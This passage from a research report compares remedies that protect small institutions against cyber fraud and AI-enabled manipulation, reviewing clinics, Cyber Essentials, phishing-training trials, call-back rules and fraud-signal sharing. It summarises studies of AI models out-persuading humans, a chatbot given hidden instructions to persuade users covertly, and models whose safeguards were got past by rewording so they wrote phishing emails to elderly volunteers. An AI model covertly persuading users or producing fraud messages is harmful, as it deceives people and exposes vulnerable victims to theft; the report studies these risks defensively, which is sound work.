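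Recruitment was also hard, as few managers accept free help from an organisation they have never heard of, however good the help is. Phone calls to more than 1,100 utilities produced 161 expressions of interest, and only a handful of those utilities began. Most of the finishers came through trade associations. WaterISAC's *Cyber Resilience* reports that 59 utilities took part in the first phase and that the second aimed for 150 more. Only 72 had begun by the end, so the second phase seems to have added about 13.

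### A checklist that did the work of an adviser

The NCSC has some evidence that a better tool can get small organisations to act without human help. Its *Motivating small organisations to take action* describes a study of 67 businesses with fewer than ten staff. Each received one of three versions of the same basic advice and had two weeks to complete as many of about 17 steps as it liked.

| Version | Average steps completed |
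|---|---|
| The NCSC's existing guide | 1.38 |
| A new article that broke the advice into short actions | 1.48 |
| A toolkit with the same actions, progress tracking and rewards | 4.00 |

Rewriting the advice made almost no difference, so most of the gain must have come from the tracking and rewards. Each group had only about 22 members. The NCSC paid the businesses to take part and relied on their reports of what they had done. In a separate check, though, an adviser inspected 133 steps that six businesses had marked as done and judged 93% of them correct.

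The toolkit then ran for five months with unpaid users and drew around 2,500 visitors. Those who completed at least one step completed an average of 7.9 out of about 30, but that average excludes visitors who completed none. The NCSC also thinks many of the users already cared about security.

So a good tool can nearly triple the number of steps a very small business completes and still leave three-quarters of them undone. The two sides of this dispute may be right about different tasks. A checklist can explain how to turn on two-factor authentication, because the process is much the same everywhere. But a general checklist can't list the companies that send email in one charity's name, or set out who should approve its payments when the office manager is on holiday. Someone who has talked to the staff will probably do better at those tasks.

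### Clinics, volunteer corps and regional centres

American states and universities supply that person in three main ways. In a cybersecurity clinic, supervised students do risk assessments and write policies for local organisations, usually for free. A state cyber corps consists of volunteer professionals who work under state oversight and can be called out after an attack. At a regional security operations centre, professionals and students watch networks for intrusions and respond to them. The University of Texas at Austin opened a new office for one of these centres in October 2026 (Severson, 2026, *Longhorns Strengthen Texas Cybersecurity From a New Home on Campus*).

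The table gives the number of organisations served and the value Berkeley's centre put on each type of programme in a 2026 guidebook for state governments. Help Net Security's *US states step up cyber defenses to protect local communities* reports the values, and the clinic count comes from Claremont Graduate University's *The Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics 2025 Highlights* (2026).

| Programme | Organisations served | Estimated yearly value of one programme |
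|---|---|---|
| Clinics | 713 in 2025, across 56 clinics | $12,000 to $150,000 |
| State cyber corps, in six states | No national count | $1.4 million to $7.5 million |
| Regional centres, in at least five states | No national count | $1.1 million to $2.6 million |

Even the clinic count is uncertain. Dakota State University's *DSU celebrates five years of the Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics* (2026) reports that the clinics served more than 900 organisations in their first five years. If they served 713 of those in 2025, they served only about 200 in all the other years, including the first half of 2026, so the two totals probably count different things.

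Either number is small compared with the need. *Open letter to prioritize community cybersecurity* (2024), addressed to the next American administration, counts 14,000 school districts and 312,000 nonprofits in the United States. At the 2025 rate, the clinics would need more than 450 years to help each of these organizations once, and the clinics also serve town governments, utilities and small businesses. Indiana University's clinic takes about 20 clients a year and has a waiting list, according to ABC57's *How IU's Cybersecurity Clinic is addressing 'cyber hygiene' while training students*.

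The dollar values need even more caution. StateScoop's *State cyber organizations provide good ROI, UC Berkeley researchers find* reports that the researchers spent six months interviewing officials and volunteers, and surveyed the programmes. Grace Menna, who led the work, wanted "hard numbers" that would persuade legislators to pay. The programmes also want legislators to pay, and they estimated at least some of the numbers themselves.

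One corps, for example, reported a yearly budget of $1.15 million and $20.1 million in "total service value" over four years. StateScoop quotes a return of 747%. Four years at that budget would cost $4.6 million, for a return of about 337%. A return of 747% would need total costs of about $2.4 million, which is possible if the budget was much smaller in the early years.

It's also unclear what "service value" measures. It probably means what a security company would have charged for the same hours, in which case it has the same weakness as the $200,000 that Kizzee cites for MS-ISAC's services. This method could also understate the benefit, since an hour spent writing a rule about phoning suppliers might be worth $200 at market rates but could stop a charity from losing $4,000. The values in the table also don't subtract the cost of running the programmes.

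Dakota State University started its clinic with $1 million from Google's charitable arm. Even at the top of Berkeley's range, the clinic would take almost seven years to provide services worth that much. But clinics also train students, more than 3,700 so far. The guidebook rates clinics as better at training a workforce and corps as better at defence, so a university might reasonably prefer a clinic, while a funder who mainly wants to protect charities might not.

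None of these figures shows how many attacks failed because of the help. Clinics with waiting lists could measure this fairly by drawing lots for who gets help first and comparing the two groups a year later, but they would need many clients. Suppose 5% of small organisations pay a fake invoice in a given year and a clinic's help halves that. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 900 organisations in each group, more than all the clinics together served in 2025. An easier test would be to check after a year whether clients still have the call-back rule and whether they follow it when the clinic sends a harmless fake request.

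### Cyber Essentials and its five controls

A coach or student works out what each organisation needs. A standard sets the same minimum for everyone and has somebody check it. Britain's main example is Cyber Essentials, a certificate that the government launched in 2014 after officials studied attacks on several large organisations. They concluded that at least one of five basic controls would have stopped each attack from progressing:

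- **Firewalls** let in only the traffic from the internet that the organisation needs.
- **Secure configuration** removes unnecessary services and weak settings from computers and network devices.
- **User access control** gives accounts only to authorised people, with access only to what their work requires.
- **Malware protection** stops known malicious software from running.
- **Security updates** fix known flaws in devices and software.

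For the basic certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire, a board member signs it, and a licensed company reviews the answers. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing. Both last for one year, and the basic certificate can come with free cyber insurance. The government requires certification for some contracts, and 35% of users gave that as their main reason for first getting certified, according to Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024).

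A charity could hold the certificate and still pay a fake invoice, because the office manager who sends the money is an authorised user on an updated computer. The charity might benefit more if its printing company were certified, since better access control would make the company's mailbox harder to hijack.

### The claim of 92% fewer insurance claims

In 2024 the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, said the government could now "prove" that Cyber Essentials works. Her evidence, in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, was that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim on their insurance. The government's web page, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, gives the figure without qualification. Anne W, who heads industry assurance at the NCSC, says in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* that the figure comes from the company that provides the scheme's free insurance.

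The problem is a selection effect, as with Mail Check and Early Warning. Suppose an insurer covers 2,000 careful organisations, each with a 1% chance of making a claim in a year, and 8,000 careless ones, each with a 10% chance. A thousand organisations get certified, and 900 of them are careful, because careful organisations are more likely to want certificates. Suppose also that the certificate has no effect on an organisation's chance of making a claim.

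| | Careful | Careless | Expected claims | Claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 900 | 100 | 9 + 10 = 19 | 1.9% |
| Not certified | 1,100 | 7,900 | 11 + 790 = 801 | 8.9% |

In this example, certified organisations are 79% less likely to claim, even though the certificate has no effect. If it halved their risk, they would make 9.5 claims and appear 89% less likely to claim. A figure of 92% could therefore come from a very good certificate, a mediocre one, or a useless one if low-risk organisations were even more likely to get certified.

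The actual comparison may be fairer than this example. An earlier version of the figure, 80% fewer claims on 2022 data, compared organisations with the same insurance policy, according to Pye Tait, though they could still differ in how careful they were. The contract rule also makes the comparison fairer, because it brings in companies that got certified to win government business rather than for the certificate itself. But companies that win such contracts may be better run anyway. Organisations that got their insurance free with a certificate may also be more likely to forget they have it than those that chose and paid for a policy, which would lower their claims without making them safer.

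The government can't check the insurer's figure against its own records. A minister, Kanishka Narayan, said it holds no data on whether certified organisations had reported an incident in the past year (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

Pye Tait's evaluation, which Clark also cited, couldn't settle the question. It surveyed 606 current and former users of the scheme and 516 organisations that had never been certified. Most users (82%) were confident that the controls protect them against common threats. But the uncertified organisations were about as confident in their own security, which Pye Tait put down to overconfidence. The scheme's users were more worried about an attack, at 5.8 out of 10 compared with 3.7 for the uncertified organisations. That could mean certification teaches people about the risks, or that worried people get certified.

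Pye Tait considered following organisations from before certification to afterwards, which would have separated those two explanations better. It chose to compare groups because that was quicker. It did not try to count successful attacks, partly because organisations may not disclose them, but it asked users who managed their suppliers' risks through the scheme whether incidents had fallen. Only 8% had noticed a reduction, and 57% said it was too difficult to tell. Clark nevertheless said that organisations which require the certificate from third parties "experience fewer third party cyber incidents".

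The best technical evidence is older, from a 2015 study by Such and colleagues that Pye Tait cites. In that study, the controls dealt with 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities examined. This is a good reason to think the controls work when applied properly, but it doesn't show how often small charities apply them that way.

### Who gets certified, and who pays

In the year to February 2024, 31,294 of Britain's roughly 5.66 million organisations were certified, or 0.55%. About 31% of large private companies held a certificate, compared with 3.8% of businesses with 10 to 49 staff and 0.2% of those with fewer than ten.

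By October 2025 there were 54,678 live certificates, but some organisations hold both levels. If the ratio of organisations to certificates hasn't changed since 2024, about 41,500 organisations were certified, or 0.7%. Even if every certificate belonged to a different organisation, the share would be just under 1%.

Joseph Jarnecki, a researcher at the defence think tank RUSI, told The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* that with so few users it was hard to know whether the scheme was value for money. He complained that the government had offered incentives without penalties, though he doubted that making certification compulsory would justify the cost of enforcing it. The government responded by getting large companies to ask their suppliers for certification, and six big banks and building societies agreed to explore this. The charity's printing company may then be asked for certification,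 but the charity itself won't be unless a donor or a council that funds it makes the same demand.

Requiring small organisations to meet security standards is only fair if somebody pays for it. The NCSC has paid on a small scale through its Funded Cyber Essentials Programme, which began in 2023 and gave some small charities and legal aid firms free expert help to get certified. Nobody seems to have published how those charities fared afterwards compared with similar ones that got no help. New York has combined minimum security standards for water utilities with $2.5 million to help meet them, according to Aspen Digital's *States Are Leading on Cyber Volunteering* (2025).

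### Grants and pooled funds

The largest source of funding for local defences has been the US State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program. States must pass most of the money on to local governments. StateScoop puts the program at $1 billion and credits it with getting states to think about security beyond their own agencies, in places like fire stations, schools and small utilities. That is about 20 times MS-ISAC's former annual federal funding. But no published study seems to compare attacks on the governments that received help with attacks on similar ones that didn't.

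Charities and other nonprofits outside the United States have had to look elsewhere. In 2026 a group of their leaders asked governments, donors and technology companies for help in the International Civil Society Centre's *An Open Letter from Civil Society Leaders*. The signatories include the heads of the sight charity Sightsavers and the World YWCA, along with some people who work in security. They made four requests:

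1. Donors should treat digital resilience as a core part of what they fund, and could use the Common Good Cyber Fund, a dedicated pool of money, if they have no programme of their own.
2. Donors and AI companies should help organisations hire and train security staff and adopt AI safely.
3. Donors should pay for shared capabilities, including information-sharing centres for civil society.
4. Governments and companies should include civil society in their own exchanges of warnings and joint exercises.

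The first request addresses a real problem, because many donors fund projects but regard security as overhead. Even an extra 2% on a $50,000 grant, or $1,000, would cover the charity's $660 mail plan and about four and a half hours of a contractor's time to configure it.

The letter's timetable is harder to defend for manipulation. Its signatories list information manipulation and cyberattacks as common threats, but argue that donors have 6 to 12 months to act before criminals get models as good at finding software flaws as Anthropic's Mythos. That deadline makes sense for software flaws, but not for fake invoices, which criminals can already write. The letter's third request would help more, because a centre for charities could share the bank details on fake invoices that will never reach MS-ISAC, which serves only governments.

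The Common Good Cyber Fund has published no results showing what its grants achieved. The fund is young, so it would be unfair to expect much yet, but it could easily record now which applicants it turned down and follow both them and the grant recipients.

### Volunteers leave, and the help ends

Volunteers and students eventually leave, and a student who connects Coop to a residents' forum may graduate just before an update breaks the connection. Help Net Security lists keeping participants among these programmes' main difficulties, along with funding, staffing and administration. Menna and Sarah Powazek, who both work at Berkeley's centre, write in their Aspen Digital article that the quality of help also varies from place to place.

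Turnover disrupts a clinic's help less than a lone volunteer's, because the university keeps the teaching staff and the client's records. Menna and Powazek want established programmes to share templates with new ones and to pass clients on to permanent support, such as a regional centre or a paid security provider. Passing on the poorest clients is difficult, because they came to the clinic when they couldn't pay a provider.

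Temporary help suits some jobs better than others. A rule that two people approve any change to a supplier's bank details can last for years after one visit if new staff hear about it, while software updates, DMARC rules and moderation queues need continuing attention. It would make sense to use short-term helpers mainly for jobs that last without them, and to spend scarce money on continuing services for the rest. Cyber Essentials partly addresses the need for continuing attention through its yearly renewal, which requires another check, though only of the five controls.

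Subsidies may also pay for what would have happened anyway. Pye Tait found that users of Cyber Essentials thought it highly likely they would have adopted the controls without the certificate. If a fund spends $1,000 on certifying each of 100 charities, and 60 of them would have got certified on their own, it has spent $100,000 to add 40 certificates, or $2,500 each.

Pye Tait itself suspected that the users were overestimating themselves, and some told its interviewers that certification had revealed weaknesses they hadn't known about. The waste should also be smaller among very small organisations. Only two in a thousand of the smallest private businesses are certified, so a fund that picked tiny charities at random would rarely pay for one that was about to do it anyway. But funds usually wait for applications, and the charity with time to fill in the form is most likely to have managed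 without the money. Trade associations could help, as they did with the water utilities, by approaching members that would never have applied.

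## How well AI-enabled manipulation works, and whether training stops it

People who disagree about who should protect small institutions often disagree about how large the danger is. Results from recent experiments differ widely between open persuasion, covert persuasion and fraud, and most of the experiments did not measure real harm.

### Persuasion in a conversation people agreed to have

The strongest evidence that AI persuades well comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers randomly chose an AI model or a human as the persuader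 and didn't tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, because people's answers can change a little when they answer twice.

Compared with that control group, the AI models moved opinions by about 13 points, ordinary online workers by 4.7, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and could win £1,000. Two practice sessions against the AI that had beaten them made no clear difference.

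The AI's lead seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Persuasion closely followed the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants mostly could not tell which persuaders had made things up.

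In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years got about 7p more per person, and the AI got 21p more. A fake charity could use the same method, though donations from a £1 bonus are weak evidence of how people would treat larger sums.

Among the people the researchers reached again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. This fading limits a campaign that has to hold people's opinions until a vote, but a fraudster only needs a victim to stay convinced until the payment goes through.

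### Persuasion slipped into everyday use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people who were using a chatbot for everyday tasks rather than to discuss politics. They built the chatbot and paid registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 users to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey.

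The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader three-question scale, the covert effect was just detectable and about a tenth the size of the open one.

About a factor of two in that tenfold gap arises because many people in the covert group never saw the argument. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, but 40% still never saw it mentioned. Adjusting for this roughly doubles the covert effect, to about a fifth of the open one. The covert arguments' brevity probably explains the rest of the gap. Sentences about basic income totaled 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.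 Users who were likely to see the argument more often were no more persuaded.

So the two experiments are compatible. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of a persuasive conversation that takes place, while Velez and colleagues measured what happens when such conversations are rare and short. Velez and colleagues also reproduced the large effect with an open conversation. Timing exaggerates the contrast, though, because they measured the 21 points immediately after the conversation. If that effect faded as it did for Hackenburg and colleagues, about 3 points would be left some months later.

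Covert persuasion worked better when the chatbot did not have to raise the subject itself. In a side test, Velez and colleagues told users to discuss social media with a chatbot, which for some users had hidden instructions to present social media favourably. The effect was about five times that of the instructions about basic income, and more than half of it remained three weeks later.

A forum thread about a homeless shelter is also already on the subject, so a bot doesn't have to bring it up, and everyone who opens the thread may read the bot's argument. AI replies changed minds unusually often on r/ChangeMyView, but members there had asked strangers to argue with them. Most readers of a residents' forum skim a few short posts and never reply, which is closer to reading a 54-word aside than to having a 14-minute conversation. A bot there could therefore have more effect than the chatbot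 with hidden instructions, but probably much less than Hackenburg and colleagues' AI.

Neither experiment tested a bot posing as a neighbour, or fifty such bots agreeing with one another. In those cases, the apparent number of supporters might matter more than any argument. If the emails to the air district changed any votes, it was probably because they seemed to come from many people.

Users partly noticed the covert persuasion. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it, even though its instructions were restrained. A company that persuades users covertly therefore risks losing customers, a risk the owner of a throwaway forum account doesn't face. The experiment covered only one issue, which the researchers chose because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change, and participants knew they might see persuasive material.

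### Phishing emails to older volunteers

The most relevant test of AI-written fraud messages on a vulnerable group is Heiding and Lermen's *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025). Working with Reuters journalists, they recruited 108 volunteers from a large seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in the north of the state. The volunteers, who had agreed to take part in a study about emails, each received one to three phishing emails written by AI models. Safeguards varied widely between the models, and simple changes of wording got past many of them.

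Twelve people, or 11%, clicked on a link, and the researchers counted them as compromised. The link led to a page explaining the study, so nobody gave up a password or lost money.

With so few volunteers, the true rate for similar people could be from about 6% to 18%. Heiding and Lermen suggest that the volunteers may have been more careful than usual because they knew the study was about emails. The volunteers may also have been less careful, since they had agreed to receive messages from researchers.

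The main gap is that nobody sent similar volunteers phishing emails written by people. The 11% therefore shows that AI-written phishing can fool older people, but not that it fools more of them than human-written phishing does. The rate per email was about 4.5%, well within the range for ordinary phishing templates sent to office workers. In the earlier experiment that included human experts, AI only matched them, so the larger danger is probably how little such emails now cost.

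One of the twelve, a retired doctor aged 85, said he had recently almost lost money in a real scam. He had believed the message, but his bank declined the transaction.

### Two studies of training that seem to disagree

Employers usually respond to phishing with training, and often with simulated phishing. In a simulation, the employer sends staff harmless fake emails, and anyone who clicks gets a page of advice or a short course.

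Training against fake emails works well, according to *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025). The study followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 subsidiaries of one European holding company through 2024. Anyone who fell for a fake email had to complete a short course before going back to work. In January, before the training began, 8.5% of the emails succeeded. The rate halved within about six months and averaged 4.2% in the last quarter.

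Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 fake-email campaigns that an American university ran between 2016 and 2020, involving 19,341 employees. They found instead that clicking on one fake email and seeing the advice page made an employee 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click on the next one. They say a friendly page with no consequences may teach people that clicking is safe.

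The range is wide because the researchers had to separate the effect of a click from the fact that some people click more than others. Employees who had just clicked were about 11 points more likely to click again than those who hadn't. Differences between employees explain nearly all of that gap if the true effect of a click is 1.4 points, which is the interpretation the researchers emphasise, but only about a third of it if the effect is 7.1 points.

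Neither study had an untrained group. At the university, everyone who clicked saw a page, so it is unclear whether the page did any harm or the click alone would have had the same effect. Pages that combined an emotional appeal with clear instructions for reporting the email seemed to remove the problem, but each page came with its own fake email, so the effect of the page is hard to separate from the effect of the email.

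At the 20 companies, several things besides training could have lowered the rate:

- **The emails varied.** Some templates fooled nobody and one fooled 36% of recipients. If January's emails were harder than December's, the rate would have fallen even if nobody had learned anything.
- **Staff came and went.** New employees were under a tenth of the workforce during hiring periods but accounted for about a quarter of the successful attacks, which makes them at least three times as likely to fall for one. Having no newcomers would lower the overall rate by about a sixth, so turnover can explain some of the change but not a halving.
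- **People were on holiday.** The lowest rate, 2.8%, came in August, when many employees were away and not reading their email.

Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of the people who fell for one email never fell for another. Chance would produce much the same result even if nobody learned anything. If every employee had a constant 5% chance of falling for each of ten emails, nearly four in five of those who fell for any would fall for only one.

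Even a careful-looking analysis can make training seem to work. If someone clicks on two out of ten emails at random, the chance that they click on the email right after a click is one in nine, because only one click is left among the other nine emails. After an email they ignored, the chance is two in nine. Comparing each person with their own record therefore makes a click seem to halve the risk of another. Hydari and colleagues ran a standard analysis of this kind, which showed clicking falling by 8.8 points after training, but they rejected the result as an artefact.

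### What happened when researchers kept an untrained group

The largest recent randomised trial avoids most of these problems. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) report on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, who received a fake phishing email each month for eight months. The hospital randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page if they clicked. Each type of email went to some people in every group, so differences in difficulty affected all groups alike.

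Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average. The table shows some of the results, including the range across the four kinds of training.

| Subject of the fake email | Clicked, untrained | Clicked, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Change to holiday policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |
| Change to dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 9.8–10.2% |
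| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Password reset | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |

The subject of the email affected clicks far more than the training did. An organisation that sent the holiday email in January and the document email in June would have seen clicks fall by about two-thirds among people it had never trained. The most successful emails were the most routine, which suggests that training staff to spot a fake invoice may be difficult.

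One reason for the small effect is that people got training only after a click, and more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who finished an interactive course were 19% less likely to click later, but Ho and colleagues accept that the people who finish such courses may simply be more careful.

Tóth and colleagues think compulsory training works better than voluntary training. They were responding to *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), a 15-month experiment with more than 14,000 employees of one company. It found that showing people advice after they clicked a phishing link made them no more resilient and may have made them more susceptible.

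Other evidence counts against that explanation. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested compulsory training videos, with or without interactive exercises, on 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. Neither version significantly changed how often people clicked or reported the fake phishing emails. Clicks rose from 7% for emails that were easy to spot to 15% for hard ones. The untrained group was small because the company had to train most of its staff that year, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. At the San Diego hospital, employees who had recently taken the compulsory annual course clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before. Neither trial tested a compulsory course given straight after a mistake, so Tóth and colleagues could still be right about that kind of training.

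Training may help more by getting people to report suspicious emails. Lain and colleagues found that staff reports revealed new phishing campaigns quickly. But this depends on many people receiving the same email, and a fake invoice may reach only a charity's office manager.

### If a small institution can afford one measure

For an institution that makes payments, a call-back rule is a better choice than training. Training relies on people noticing that a message is false, but Heiding and Lermen point out that a malicious message can be identical in form to a legitimate one. A call-back rule applies to every change of payment details, no matter how well AI wrote the message.

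No randomised trial seems to have tested call-back rules, so the case for them rests on how they work and on individual examples, such as the community treasurer who phoned the chair. Even so, they look much more effective than training. The charity in the earlier example can expect to lose $1,000 a year to fake invoices. Trained employees in the hospital trial were about a tenth less likely to click. If that carried over to invoices, training would save the charity about $100 a year. A call-back rule that staff followed only half the time would save about $500, assuming that a call always exposes the fraud. It would save as much as training even if staff followed it only one time in ten.

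A good rule is that nobody pays into a new or changed account until someone has phoned the payee, on a number the charity had before the request arrived, and asked them to read out the account number. Reading the number to the payee is riskier because a busy person may just say yes. The caller should write down the date and whom they spoke to. A change of phone number needs the same check, made by calling the old number, because a thief with access to the payee's email could send a new phone number first and new bank details a month later.

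The rule also needs to cover requests that seem to come from the charity's own director, with no exception for urgency. Otherwise staff will skip it in the cases that matter. They need little training beyond a few minutes' explanation, and the calls might take an hour or two a year.

The rule won't help if the supplier was fake from the start, because the thief will answer the phone. It also won't stop someone from typing a password into a fake login page. Against fake login pages, Ho and colleagues suggest that organisations with limited money look first at technical measures, such as physical security keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site. A school whose main worry is stolen accounts should probably start there.

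A call-back rule would not help a volunteer forum, because the forum makes no payments. There is also little evidence that training would help, since these studies tested whether people click on links, not whether moderators can learn to recognise a bot that posts like a neighbour.

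## Which cybersecurity remedies carry over to manipulation

A call-back rule works because people check whether the account belongs to the payee instead of judging the message. Many of the best cybersecurity measures also replace judgement with a factual check, and do so automatically. Whether they would also work against manipulation depends on why they are effective.

### What the successful remedies have in common

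Four things helped DMARC block emails forged in HMRC's name. HMRC publishes which servers may send its mail, so a machine can check whether an email came from one of them. Almost everyone agrees that forging a tax office's address is hostile, so blocking the emails is uncontroversial. Criminals reused the same address hundreds of millions of times, so one rule stopped a great many attempts. And taxpayers never see the blocked emails, so they don't have to judge them.

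Most remedies have only some of these properties. The Center for Internet Security's *Election Security Spotlight*, a briefing for American election offices, points out that sharing indicators depends mainly on reuse. Security updates don't depend on reuse, because repairing a flaw stops every attacker from exploiting it. But a persuasive argument has no such flaw to repair.

The table applies the four properties to each form of manipulation.

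| Property | Fraud and impersonation | Simulated public opinion | Covert persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine can check a fact | Often. Software can check which server sent an email, or whether a payee's name matches the account. It can't check whether a supplier really changed banks. | Rarely. What matters is whether a real person agreed to the message, and the text doesn't show that. | Almost never. The missing fact is who is behind the argument. |
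| People agree that it is hostile | Yes. The victim, the bank and the police all want to stop the theft. | Partly. Most people object to invented residents, but genuine campaigns also send thousands of similar letters. | Little. The argument itself is usually lawful, and people disagree about what a speaker has to disclose. |
| Attackers reuse something | Usually. Bank accounts, phone numbers and domains take money or effort to replace. | Sometimes. Large operations reuse accounts and websites, but a one-off local campaign may not. | Possibly nothing. AI can reword every message, and one account may be enough. |
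| The target has nothing to judge | Sometimes. A bank or phone company can block a payment or call, but a convincing invoice still reaches a person. | Rarely. A platform can remove accounts, but a council still has to decide what the remaining letters are worth. | No. The attack works through the reader's own judgement. |

AI has changed the third row most. Copied text used to be a good indicator, but AI can now reword it with almost no effort. Thieves still tend to reuse bank accounts, but someone who only wants to change readers' minds needs neither a bank account nor a link.

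### Shared lists of scam addresses and numbers

Fraud does best on this test and has the most promising attempt to copy the cybersecurity model, the Global Signal Exchange. The exchange began in January 2025 and collects and shares signs of fraud, such as web and email addresses. Technology companies, financial firms and public bodies supply the data, according to SecurityBrief UK, a trade news site. Oxford Information Labs, a British non-profit, runs the exchange, and Google co-founded it.

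Members of the Global Signal Exchange, which the Global Anti-Scam Alliance helped to develop, have to pass vetting, and each chooses who receives its data, according to the alliance's *Update on the Global Signal Exchange*. Small specialists can take part. The alliance's *Internet's Top Scambaiter Kitboga Joins Global Signal Exchange* describes how Seraph Secure, a company founded in 2023, agreed to share its records of thousands of fake technical-support scams with every member. A charity with ten staff has little reason to apply, because it benefits without doing any work when its bank or mail provider acts on the signals.

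The best evidence comes from a case study that the exchange published in May 2026. Britain's National Crime Agency shared 87 email addresses and 4 web addresses, which Google's staff used to find Gmail accounts linked to a criminal network. New Business' *How 87 email addresses became 50,000 disruptions* (2026) reports that this led to action against nearly 50,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 5,000 fake websites. Neither could have done it alone, because the police had the leads and Google could see what connected them. But this is the exchange's own account of a success, and it doesn't show how many of the accounts Google would have found anyway, how quickly the criminals replaced them, or how much money anyone saved.

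The other published figures mostly describe volume. The exchange held 135 million signals in March 2025 and has since reached 1.2 billion, according to SecurityBrief US. ACAMS, an association for specialists in financial crime, says the exchange passes on more than a million a day. These figures share the weakness of Britain's counts of blocked clicks. Accuracy also matters at this volume, because if one signal in a thousand were wrong, the exchange would pass on more than 1,000 innocent addresses every day. Nobody seems to have published the real error rate.

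### A sharing centre for foreign manipulation

The FIMI-ISAC copies the information-sharing centre more directly. FIMI stands for foreign information manipulation and interference, the European Union's term for campaigns such as Russia's use of fake news sites. The FIMI-ISAC dates from 2023, and the EU's diplomatic service called it a step towards a genuine network of defenders that includes civil society (EEAS, 2024).

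FIMI-ISAC's members pool case studies and put them into common formats such as STIX, which cybersecurity centres use to exchange indicators, and DISARM, a catalogue of manipulation techniques. *Collective Findings I* (2024) combined members' work on elections in the first half of that year. It describes the centre as a group of "like-minded organisations" that does not itself act against campaigns. The contributors were mostly fact-checkers and research groups, such as Spain's Maldita.es and EU DisinfoLab, and included no town hall, school or forum. Unlike MS-ISAC's members, which are local governments that criminals attack, FIMI-ISAC's members mainly study attacks on other people.

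The tools would also be difficult for a small institution to use. EDMO BELUX (2025), a Belgian and Luxembourg research hub, assessed OpenCTI, a cybersecurity platform for storing and linking reports of attacks. It found that users need a solid grasp of intelligence analysis and of STIX, a standard format for sharing threat data, and that the platform lacks features made for disinformation.

Large campaigns do reuse their networks. EEAS (2026) analysed 540 incidents in 2025, involving about 10,500 websites and social media accounts, and found that networks used against Moldova's elections were turning up in Armenia. AI played a part in 147 of the incidents, up from 41 the year before, yet the networks remained recognisable. The sample favours campaigns that are easy to find, though, and would not include emails sent to a local regulator. About 88% of the recorded content came from X, partly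 because researchers can get data from X more easily than from most other platforms.

It is hard to say what the FIMI-ISAC has achieved. EU DisinfoLab lists training at least 200 people and halving monitoring costs as hoped-for results of a project by FIMI-ISAC members. FIMI-ISAC's *The Czech Republic Election Country Report* found no coordinated operation capable of changing the result of the 2025 parliamentary election and credited cooperation between Czech institutions, media and civil society, but the election might have gone just as well without the FIMI-ISAC.

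There is better evidence on what platforms do with researchers' reports. The table draws on Alliance4Europe's *Making the National Centre for Information Defence (NCID) work* (2026), a briefing by a FIMI-ISAC member.

| Election | What researchers found | What the platform did |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, May 2025 | 279 fake X accounts posing as Polish voters | X had suspended 4 a month after the operation began |
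| Hungary, April 2026 | Items on Meta's platforms, and 15 identical Google ads | Meta removed 73% of the reported items, often within a day; Google removed none of the ads |
| Sweden, 2026 | 8,505 fake X accounts | X had acted on fewer than 1% |

Google helped disrupt nearly 50,000 accounts in the fraud case but left up all 15 ads in the election case. Different teams probably handled the two, and the ads may not have broken Google's rules. But the difference fits the second row of the earlier table, since a company can close a fraudster's account without anybody accusing it of taking sides.

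Alliance4Europe concludes that the problem is slow reaction rather than detection. That seems right for the campaigns it tracks, but it doesn't fit r/ChangeMyView, whose moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers wrote to them.

Some small institutions may soon be able to join the platform of the new European Centre for Democratic Resilience. The Brussels Times' *EU takes aim at disinformation as new network bridges research and policy* (2026) reports that the centre will open the platform to more participants after a call this autumn. The planned members are civil society groups, media, fact-checkers and researchers, so charities might qualify but town halls might not.

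### Running 20,000 emails through a detector

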